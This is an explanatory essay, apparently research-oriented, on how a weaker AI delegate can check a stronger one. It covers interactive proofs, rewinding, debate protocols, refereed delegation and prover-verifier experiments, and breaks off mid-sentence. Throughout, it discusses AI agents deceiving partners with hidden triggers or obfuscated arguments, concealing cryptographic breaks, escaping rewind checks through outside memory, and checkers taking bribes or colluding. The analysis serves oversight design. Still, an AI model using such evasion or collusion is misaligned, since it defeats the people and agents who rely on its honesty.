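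The sum-check protocol fails here at its last step. The verifier had to compute g(2, 3, 6), although the original question concerned only zeros and ones, and this was easy because g was a formula. A lawyer can say whether passage 17 is acceptable, but her judgment is undefined if the binary digits of the passage number are replaced with numbers such as 2, 3 and 6. Shamir's theorem does not carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

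Other methods fail too. Suppose a computation uses a million judgments and outputs whether the number of favourable ones is odd or even. A prover can reverse the result by changing one judgment, and a verifier that samples a thousand of them will miss the change 99.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol can avoid this difficulty for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all, which saves it no work.

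Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a program asks people for a million judgments, reports whether most were favourable, and would give the same result if any 1% of them changed. To get a false result accepted, a prover has to falsify more than 10,000 judgments. If the verifier picks 700 judgments at random and asks people those questions again, its chance of missing every false one is at most 0.99^700, which is less than one in a thousand.

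The verifier also has to know that the prover did the rest of the computation properly. In the protocol, the prover claims to have a list of all the questions and answers, and proves that the computation gives the claimed result when it uses the answers from that list. The verifier reads only a few entries and checks them with the oracle. A dishonest prover might answer correctly but misreport which question the computation asked, so the prover also has to prove that the questions follow from the input. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because many lists may then be almost right, and a dishonest prover could switch between them during the questioning. The protocol prevents this by making the prover send checksums of its lists at the start. These short summaries limit which lists it can rely on later.

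Another protocol works for oracles with a strong algebraic structure, such as a database converted into a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one query to the oracle. This query restores the missing last step of sum-check, but nobody knows how to convert a lawyer's judgment into such a polynomial.

One argument for requiring robustness when the oracle is a person is that people make mistakes, so a result that one mistaken answer could reverse is not worth much anyway. This is convincing for averages and majorities, but less so for contracts. If every passage has to be acceptable, one bad passage makes the whole contract bad, and a dishonest prover has to lie only about that passage.

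One suggested safeguard is redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose that 101 people judge each of 1,000 passages. To hide one bad passage, the prover needs to falsify 51 of 101,000 answers, about 0.05%. The verifier would have to sample almost 6,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding a false one, whereas asking one person about each passage would take only 1,000 answers. So a weaker delegate can use these proofs to check how a counterpart's program would treat it on average, but the proofs give little protection against a single clause that hands over everything.

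### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that runs an AI model on its own machine can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't shape its new answer to fit what it was already asked, as a human witness can. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) builds a proof system on this, again for robust computations. It works roughly as follows.

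1. The prover runs the computation and consults the oracle as often as it needs to. It makes a complete record of the questions, answers and intermediate steps, and stores the record in an error-correcting code, so that even a small change to the contents alters much of the coded version. It does not send the record.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state at this point.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The prover cannot adapt an answer to the other questions, because it never knows what they were. In effect it has to answer from a record that it fixed in advance.
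4. From a few symbols, the verifier checks that the record is close to one of a valid run with the claimed result. This takes several rounds. In each, the prover computes a further long message, and the verifier saves the state and questions it in the same way.
5. The verifier picks some oracle questions from the record at random, recovers the prover's answers to them, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

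The verifier reads the description of the computation once. After that, its work depends mostly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. Guan and colleagues prove that a cheating prover, however powerful, succeeds at most a third of the time. Repeating the check reduces this further.

They also tested the protocol, using as the oracle a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computations consulted it between 2^8 and 2^26 (about 67 million) times. At a soundness error of 2^-40, about one in a trillion, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries. Leaving out the one-time step, verifying was faster than doing the computation only when the computation made about seven million queries or more. At the largest size, it took an eighth of the time. If each query went to a paid expert, the saving in queries would matter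 much more than the running time.

Guan and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. The low number of queries also suggests that the test computations were very robust. By the sampling arithmetic above, 76 random checks reduce the chance of error to one in a trillion only if about 30% of the answers must be false to produce a false result. If 1% were enough, the verifier would need about 2,800 checks, which is still far fewer than 67 million but a lot of questions for a human expert.

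The guarantee depends on the prover keeping no memory after the rewind. Guan and colleagues stress that a cheating prover with outside storage can break this guarantee. A network connection would be enough, since the prover could leave itself a note on a server. Even a clock might help the prover by showing that time had passed since the saved state, and perhaps how many questions the verifier had already asked.

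In AI training this condition is easy to accept, because the developer owns the machine. In a merger the stronger delegate runs on its own hardware and may refuse to move to the other side's. Even an honest delegate would have good reasons to refuse, so the weaker side can infer little from a refusal. A verifier that can rewind the delegate could keep asking questions until it has copied the whole record, or rehearse the negotiation a thousand times to find the lowest offer the delegate would accept.

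The stronger delegate might agree to use a neutral host, or trusted hardware that both sides accept. It might also send a separate program to act as prover, since the guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the prover. But if the claim is about the delegate's own choices, that program has to contain the delegate or a copy of it. The weaker side must also be confident that the stronger one can't tamper with whichever machine they use.

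### Assumptions about what the prover cannot do

The sum-check protocol is statistically sound. The limit on a cheating prover's chance of success holds however powerful the prover is, because it comes from counting the points where two different polynomials can agree. Many of the most efficient proof systems are only computationally sound, which means a prover could cheat if it could solve certain problems that are widely believed to be too hard.

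For example, a prover can commit to a long record by sending a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. Later it reveals a few entries and shows that they match the fingerprint. This makes rewinding unnecessary, as long as the prover cannot find two different records with the same fingerprint. A prover that found two could wait for the verifier's questions and then reveal entries from whichever record suited it. Blockchains use proof systems of this general type, called SNARGs.

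| Protocol | Handles human judgment? | Sound against | What the weaker side has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | No | Provers of any power | An exact formula |
| Chen and colleagues, statistical version | If the result is robust | Provers of any power | More work, which grows with the size of the computation |
| Chen and colleagues, computational version | If the result is robust | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | Very little work, and trust in a hardness assumption |
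| Guan and colleagues | If the result is robust | Provers of any power that have no outside memory | Control of the prover's machine |

A hardness assumption is a claim about what nobody can do, and the weaker delegate has to make it about a counterpart that is assumed to know more methods. Some events of autumn 2026 show why this is uncomfortable.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". One can solve this by trying all 2^n settings. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero, which is as many steps as trying every setting of a fixed share of the switches. Researchers have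 derived hundreds of other results from the hypothesis.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-produced proof that the hypothesis is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the claimed running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows almost as fast as n but eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis.

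Experts seem to be accepting the result, though as of December 2026 independent reviewers appear not to have published a report that settles the matter. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported on an AI news site that Impagliazzo and Paturi were reviewing OpenAI's proof at the start of November. During November, Brunner and colleagues treated the hypothesis as false. So did Strassle (2026), who built a new theorem on the algorithms in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still referred to the algorithms as claims.

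The companies also released versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and this removes most doubt about the steps. But as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out, people still have to check that the formal statement being proved means what the companies say it means.

Even if the proofs are right, they have no immediate practical use. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) assumed OpenAI's proof was correct and asked how large a problem has to be before the new method is faster than trying every setting. The answer depends on a constant that OpenAI did not state. If that constant were 3, trying every setting would remain quicker until a problem had around 10^126 switches, and the observable universe contains only some 10^80 atoms. For problems with a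 limited number of rules per switch, Dias and Lima calculated the constants and found that the proof does not guarantee any speedup on inputs small enough for anyone to ever write down.

The result does not break encryption either, as NDTV notes, relaying a report by WIRED. Encryption never depended on the hypothesis, which concerns the worst case as problems grow without limit, while cryptography needs typical cases to be hard at particular sizes. Guan and colleagues mention a further claim, also under review, that the new algorithms would give a faster method for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much public-key cryptography relies. But an algorithm that is faster in the limit may be useless at the key sizes used in practice.

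A weaker delegate should worry about how the assumption failed. Specialists had relied on it for 27 years, and then two AI systems found a way round it within weeks of each other. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) lists two other well-known hardness assumptions that were refuted that autumn with help from AI, and adds one that he refuted himself in a long chat with one of OpenAI's models. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) observes that a main reason for believing such assumptions had been years of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm. Those failures are evidence about the people who tried, and a new and more capable party may do better.

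These companies published what they found, but a delegate that had found such an algorithm would gain most by keeping it secret and continuing to offer proofs that rely on the old assumption. Nobody has reported a practical attack of this sort. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog (*Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*) that, according to his sources, AI companies had begun to investigate discreetly whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

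Abandoning hardness assumptions altogether would be an overreaction. Brunner and colleagues show that most results based on the old hypothesis survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. A verifier can similarly leave a safety margin by choosing longer keys and fingerprints and avoiding the newer, bolder assumptions. A larger gap between the two delegates calls for a wider margin, but the weaker delegate doesn't know how large the gap is. When a merger puts everything the verifier's principal owns at stake, the verifier should use a protocol with statistical soundness if it has the resources.

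### Claims in ordinary language

Delegates will want to check many claims that nobody has turned into a computation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, try to extend the method to a person reviewing a language model's argument. The claim stays fixed while the person asks for details and checks them one at a time. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out.

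The probability that the person accepts a false claim is provably no higher than a chosen limit, whatever strategy the model uses. The proof requires whoever applies the method to supply two figures for each round: how often a check can pass when the claim is false, and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, she would need about 600 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, while checking every requirement in turn would take only 200. If she also wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of her checks, a perfect schedule would pass all 600 only about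 once in 400 attempts. Zhang and colleagues discuss this trade-off: each extra check makes her more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one. The method works better when a false claim must produce errors in many places, or when each check is very easy. In another of their examples, which uses assumed figures for mental effort, five small randomised checks of a matrix product are reliable enough, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort is not.

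In simulations, a second language model played the reviewer and rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model had been told to defend. On difficult exam questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

The claims can be in ordinary language, but each must be definitely true or false, and a question provides evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a lie. "This schedule has no conflicts" meets both conditions. For a claim such as "I will treat your principal fairly after the merger", it is hard to think of a question that meets the second. The weaker delegate can ask for reasons and get excellent ones, but under this method an answer that only clarifies the claim doesn't count as evidence.

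### What someone would have to write down about an objective

The coffee test showed only that the stronger delegate could tell two shipments apart. If one shipment had been stored in a damp warehouse, the delegate could have passed by noticing the smell, even if both contained the same variety of bean. Interactive proofs are limited in the same way, because they show only that a stated computation gives a stated result. The verifier still has to decide what follows from that.

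To use one on an objective, somebody would have to write a statement such as this:

*For every situation s in the set S, program A chooses an action whose predicted outcome, according to the model M, scores at least t on the scale U.*

Each letter stands for something that must be exact. A is the stronger delegate's whole program, including its weights, its memory and the tools it can call. Only the stronger delegate can supply A, and if it keeps learning after the merger, the proof no longer describes it. U measures how well an outcome serves the weaker side's principal. The weaker delegate is best placed to write U, although it knows its principal's wishes imperfectly. It could have people score the outcomes instead, but then it needs a robust result and learns mainly about averages.

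The model M predicts what each action leads to. The stronger delegate can probably write the better model, but it could also write one in which a harmful action appears to turn out well. The weaker delegate would then receive a valid proof about a misleading prediction.

The choice of S matters most. A statement that covers the right inputs has an advantage over a test, because an agent may recognise a simulated merger and behave well until it is over. If S contains every input the agent could receive, it includes those of the real merger, so an agent that would seize the assets makes the statement false whether or not it can recognise a test. For a large neural network, though, no prover can work through so many inputs. The two sides would have to settle for a smaller set or a random sample, and an agent that betrays its partner only in rare circumstances could satisfy the statement.

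If the stronger delegate drafts S, it can leave out the situations in which it plans to cheat. The weaker delegate would leave out any situation it didn't think of, as the auditors of planted models did when they failed to think of the right hypothesis. A third party could write standard statements for many mergers, as lawyers write standard contracts, but it would also have to foresee what an agent more capable than itself might do.

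Even a perfect statement of this form describes what the program does, but not why it does it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, also applies here. A proof system cannot yet take "A's objective is U" as input, because nobody has given an exact test for which objective a neural network has.

The weaker delegate can do much better with small programs that have narrow jobs, and most of its principal's money may pass through such programs. It can say exactly what a payment program must never do, or which rule should divide the profits each month. It can therefore write the statement itself and have the stronger delegate prove it. If the proof is statistically sound and the program that runs is the one in the statement, the weaker delegate can rely on the proof however much more capable the stronger delegate is.

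## Using rival strong agents to check each other

A proof from a single strong prover gives little protection when one bad clause can ruin a whole contract, because a verifier that samples a few clauses will probably miss the bad one. A second strong agent could read the entire contract and identify the bad clause, so the weaker delegate would only have to judge that clause. The delegate doesn't have to know which strong agent is honest, but at least one of them must be.

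### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose two strong agents run the same program for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps and report different results. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how the weaker delegate, which cannot run the program itself, can still find out who is wrong.

Both agents start from the same state, meaning the full contents of the program's memory. The weaker delegate asks each for a fingerprint of the state at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the agents part ways somewhere in the second half, and otherwise they have already done so in the first. The delegate then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Say the liar's states are wrong from step 700,001 onwards:

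| Round | Step asked about | Do the agents agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,361 to 720,896 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 700,001 | No | 700,001 |

The agents now agree on the state after 700,000 steps but disagree about the result of the next step. One of them is honest, so the state they agree on must be correct. The weaker delegate runs that step, using the few pieces of memory it requires, and sees which agent lied. In total, the delegate has compared 20 pairs of fingerprints and run one step of the computation.

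As *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains, a liar can pass the last check only by finding two different states with the same fingerprint, so this version is computationally sound. Canetti and his co-authors also give a statistically sound protocol with one round of questions, for computations that split well into parallel parts. Their prototype, Quin, checked ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers, and they found it practical. One of their protocols is now used commercially among competing provers, according to *Refereed Learning* (2025).

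The honest agent needs enough computing power to run the program, but it doesn't need to be as cunning as the liar, because the liar cannot change the result of step 700,001, however capable it is. But if both agents report the same false result, there is no dispute, and the weaker delegate accepts it without checking anything.

### Debate about claims that need judgment

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends the idea to questions that only a person can settle. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

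One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose an agent claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. It then has to say how many lie below 500,000, which forces it to put the extra prime in one half of the range or the other. Its opponent names the half with the wrong count, the agent splits that half and gives a count for each part, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

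Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike Shamir's theorem for a single prover, this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment. It holds because a debate ends in an ordinary question that a person can answer.

The judge also needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge must read. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, each combining two bits into one, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that name the gate, then its claimed output and its two inputs, for 23 bits in all.

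The 2018 theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real agent has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption for a narrower set of problems. One agent writes out its whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The honest side does little more work than the original task requires, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed to catch a single bad step doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

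This method requires an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end, but a very capable agent may reach correct conclusions by reasoning that nobody could write out that way.

People also disagree with each other, and a variant of the protocol allows for this. Suppose an agent reviewing research on caffeine leaves out a study and claims that 75% of people would find a flaw in the study's methods. If its opponent objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with 75%. The size of the poll depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in opinion, but not on the length of the review. With the constants in the published protocol, I calculate that settling one objection would take about 20 million poll responses, even when the final answer is fairly insensitive to such shifts. A practical version would have to be much less cautious, or poll a cheap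 AI model trained to predict people's responses.

Chen and colleagues list three assumptions behind debate: the agents have a real incentive to oppose each other, their abilities are equal, and one of them is truthful. Irving and his co-authors hope that training will produce the truthful one, because they expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie. They say whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

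### When nobody can find the false step

Lying can be easier than refuting a lie if the liar breaks its argument into claims that nobody can check. Suppose an agent claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is believed to be infeasible. The liar divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. The opponent has to guess which range to challenge, and the liar then divides that range into ten more. To expose the lie, the opponent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row.

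Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in practical work on debate. The judge could run the quick test for primes, but most questions have no such test. For example, a stronger delegate might claim that a proposed successor will never send money to an undeclared account, whatever messages it receives. The delegate divides the possible messages into groups and makes the same claim about each. A second agent that has seen suspicious training records may be fairly sure that some message triggers a payment, without knowing which one.

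Halving worked in the dispute over 2^20 steps because the honest agent could compute every state. Here the liar chooses the space that the honest agent would have to search, and that space is too large for the honest agent.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make the opponent an estimator, which gives probabilities for the prover's claims and no longer has to name the false one. The prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

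In the factoring example, the estimator says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which together imply that the number is not prime. The prover chooses a claim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If it gets the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. But the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a true claim, whose estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If the estimator spreads its doubt the same way in the next round, the error will probably be about one point. The last round compares the estimate with human judgment. A dishonest prover that cannot find its own false step therefore earns almost nothing.

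Honest provers also need protection from dishonest estimators. Suppose an argument has 100 true steps and its conclusion needs all of them. A dishonest estimator could claim that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. Its estimate for each step would be off by only one percentage point, but it would be completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees a win only to honest provers whose arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each step has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4.

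The protocol will reject a true claim if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. For a weaker delegate, this is safer than accepting a false claim, though the delegate may miss a good merger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which usually depend on every step being correct, and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

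The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. One factor in the bound on its work is q·2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 128 for two claims and over ten billion for ten. Under the theorem, a good enough estimator exists for any given prover, but training has to find it, and good results are guaranteed only on average over many questions. These conditions suit a company that trains two models against each other for months, but a delegate that hires a checker for one merger has only one question and no say in how the checker was trained.

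The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier draft, which defined stability wrongly.

### Sampling an argument that is not too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol. The challenger can either object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one of its claims at random, with probabilities that the challenger calculates from the argument's structure.

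Suppose a prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support its conclusion, which needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. A paper chosen at random from the 66 will be a misreported one about a quarter of the time. The prover then has to defend its claim about that paper in the same way. With three levels of this, at least about one debate in 64 exposes a lie, and 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability. Each debate ends in one human judgment, whereas the full tree of claims has 99^3, or about 970,000, endpoints. If the prover claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support its conclusion, a single false report could reverse the result, so the challenger objects and the prover loses at once.

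Honesty is the best strategy for each side here, whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. The challenger only has to understand how the claims fit together, not know which one is false. For a simple rule such as a majority, a weaker delegate could apparently do this itself, without a second agent.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and see the answers. This limit applies to the honest challenger's and the judge's questions combined. For example, if every clause in a contract has to be acceptable, somebody has to read every clause. In doubly-efficient debate the second agent does this reading, which is the main reason a weaker delegate would use that agent.

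| Method | What an honest second agent must be able to do | Where the method breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation | Run the same program | The claim is not the result of a program |
| Debate (2018) | Find the false part of any argument | The false part is too hard to find |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check an argument written out in full | Nobody can write the argument out |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimate probabilities, using more computing power than the prover | Every argument for the true claim is unstable |
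| Li and colleagues | Understand how the claims fit together | Every argument for the true claim is too sensitive |

### Hiring a checker for a merger

A weaker delegate that wants to know its counterpart's objective still has the problem of stating an exact claim. Two agents can argue for days about whether a third is fair without reaching a step that anybody can check. The second agent, or checker, is more useful as a source of examples. It might find a situation in which a copy of the stronger delegate keeps its partner's money, and the weaker delegate can then run the copy in that situation and watch what it does. Auditors of planted models often failed because they didn't think of the right hypothesis, and a strong checker can suggest some. If the checker finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how capable the checker is.

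A checker weaker than the stronger delegate is therefore good enough for only some jobs. It can settle a dispute about a program's output if it can run the program. It may be useless for finding a hidden trigger, since the stronger delegate only has to make the trigger slightly too hard for the checker to find. In a debate before a human judge, it may find the lie and still lose to a more persuasive opponent.

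The checker may also miss the same flaws as the agent it checks. Suppose the stronger delegate is honest but misses 10% of the flaws in a successor's design. If the checker also misses 10%, independently, 1% of the flaws would go undetected. If both run on the same model, they may miss mostly the same flaws, and the figure could be close to 10%. A dishonest delegate can do worse damage by testing flaws on its own copy of the checker's model until it finds one that the checker doesn't notice. The weaker delegate should therefore prefer a checker from a different developer, and shouldn't announce which one it has chosen.

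### The price of the checker's silence

A checker that finds a lie can report it or sell its silence. Take the earlier example of two delegates with assets of 70 and 30, whose merger would raise the total to 110. The stronger delegate gets 77 if it is honest and 110 if it deceives its partner successfully, so deceit yields an extra G = 33. Let s be the share of this that it offers the checker, and F the fee that the checker earns by honestly reporting the lie and loses by keeping quiet. The checker gains by colluding if

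s·G > F

A flat fee for the audit doesn't count towards F, because a checker that lies in its report collects it too. If the stronger delegate offers the checker half its gain to stay silent, F has to be at least 16.5. If F is above 33, the stronger delegate does better by being honest than by paying enough for that silence. But the weaker delegate owns only 30, so it can't promise that much. One remedy is to make the stronger delegate put down a deposit that goes to anyone who proves it lied.

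The deposit works only if the two strong agents cannot make a binding deal. If the checker can commit to silence before the stronger delegate builds the lie, they can divide the 33 as they like and nobody claims the deposit. People find such deals risky because no court will enforce them, but two strong agents that can read each other's code may be able to make a binding deal without a court.

Hiring several checkers may be cheaper than offering one large reward. Suppose the weaker delegate hires nine, keeps them apart, and promises 4 to the first one that proves a lie. Each would want at least 4 to keep quiet, so the stronger delegate would have to pay 36 for their silence, more than it gains by deceit, while the weaker delegate risks only 4. This assumes that all nine would find the lie. If only three are good enough to find it, their silence costs 12. And if the nine agree to act as a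 group, the stronger delegate can buy them all for slightly more than 4.

A checker that is rewarded for exposing lies may make false accusations to collect the reward. A false accusation fails if the dispute comes down to a step that the weaker delegate can run, but it might succeed in an argument about fairness. Making the checker put down a deposit, which it loses if its accusation fails, helps only as far as the judge gets these cases right. A checker also has little reason to look hard if it expects its target to be honest. The weaker delegate could plant a few errors in the material and reward the checker for finding them.

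In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong and colleagues (2019) describe a payment mechanism under which two self-interested provers both report honest results, even though the verifier spends no effort checking them. They assume that each prover maximises its own payoff after the cost of computing. A bribe from one prover to the other would change those payoffs, so a weaker delegate relying on the mechanism would still need a reason to think the provers were not paying each other.

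### Rivals that combine against a third party

The weaker delegate could look for a checker that already has a reason to oppose the stronger delegate, such as a direct competitor. But a competitor would lose whether the stronger delegate grew honestly or by cheating, so it might raise false alarms about a good merger.

Competitors can also cooperate when there is something to share. In an online discussion of how easily AIs might coordinate, one commenter observed that European powers fought each other constantly but divided up much of Africa and Asia mostly peacefully. The commenter imagined a Native American prophet who expected the Europeans' treaties and balance of power to protect his tribe too, and said he would have been disastrously wrong.

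I think this warning is fair, although there are historical counterexamples. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies to a shared border. Rivals are less likely to combine when they cannot easily divide what they would take, or when each fears the other's gain more than it values its own share. But most of what a delegate owns is money, computing time and data that anyone can copy, all of which are easy to divide. And if AIs can merge as easily as Dai expects, two strong rivals could settle the division by merging. The weaker delegate would then face a single counterpart that included its former checker.

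## How well weaker models have overseen stronger ones in experiments

A weaker delegate that cannot find a trustworthy checker has to rely on its own judgment. The theorems about proofs and debates mostly assume that players use the best available strategy, but real models often don't. Researchers have therefore had weak models check strong ones and counted how often the weak models succeeded.

### Training a verifier against a prover

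In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician designs the verifier's questions. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether a neural network could learn its own way of checking. In a prover-verifier game, two networks train together on yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. The more powerful prover earns one whenever the verifier says yes, even when the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

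In one example, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If there is a plus, the prover sends its position and the verifier answers yes. If there isn't, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and a well-trained verifier rejects it.

Whether training leads to this result depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Suppose half the images contain a plus and the prover commits first. If its messages carry any information, the verifier will learn to answer with a confident no when there is no plus, and the scoring rule penalizes the prover very heavily for a confident no. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information, so that the verifier has to guess. If the verifier instead commits first, to saying yes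 only when it sees a plus at the named spot, the prover has to send the true position when there is a plus, and no message will get a yes when there isn't.

Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight orders in which the prover commits, the verifier commits and the question appears. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to change.

| Order of events | Versions | Result |
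|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before the question appears | 2 | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols |
| Both commit at once, then the question appears | 1 | A sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | 1 | The prover's messages carry no information |
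| The verifier sees the question before it commits | 4 | The verifier can fix on the right answer to that question and never learns to check |

They then trained networks on two small algorithmic tasks. The verifiers still worked when the researchers froze them and optimised the prover's messages to convince them. Verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

This suggests that a weaker delegate should announce how it will check claims before its counterpart prepares any, and then keep to that rule. It can still keep its random choices secret, as the sum-check protocol requires. But the theorem assumes that the verifier has a sound rule available. If the delegate's best rule is flawed, announcing it early gives the stronger side more time to find the flaw.

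### Prover-verifier games with language models

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied the prover-verifier game to language models, repeatedly training provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. The helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool, though the main aim was to make solutions easier for people to follow. Training one model to be both correct and checkable can reduce its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second one to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but nobody has yet measured the improvement with human readers.

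In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found that the original theory's match between equilibria and sound protocols can fail without certain restrictions, such as a prover that sends a single message and never chooses it at random. Their version lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds, and scores both sides on the verifier's worst case instead of its average. They prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria of this game correspond to valid interactive proofs. Training may not find such an equilibrium, however, because it uses a limited sample of problems, and a verifier that does very well on average may still fail every time on some problem outside the sample.

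The researchers compared this protocol with the single-message game, with debate, and with a version in which the verifier can cross-examine two provers who are on the same side but cannot talk to each other. They also designed variants in which the verifier learns nothing except the answer, which might suit delegates with secrets to protect. The first task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure, and the verifier was limited so that it could not always tell by itself. When it could question one prover over several rounds, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. One simple method that works for this task is to pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. The prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but was capable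 enough to learn how to use the answers. The smallest verifiers failed even with help.

The second task was closer to something a delegate might need. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether a Python program did what its description required, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The best two, in which the verifier questioned one prover or cross-examined two, raised accuracy by about 11%. Programs that the verifier misjudged on all ten attempts were also rarest under cross-examination.

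Some of that gain may reflect a poorly trained baseline, because the lone verifier was rejecting too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by showing it the true answer in part of its training, its accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

### How success changes with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the capability gap between it and the system it oversees. Scalable oversight means any method by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger AI system. They had more than a dozen language models play four games against each other, with each model playing both overseer and opponent.

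They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

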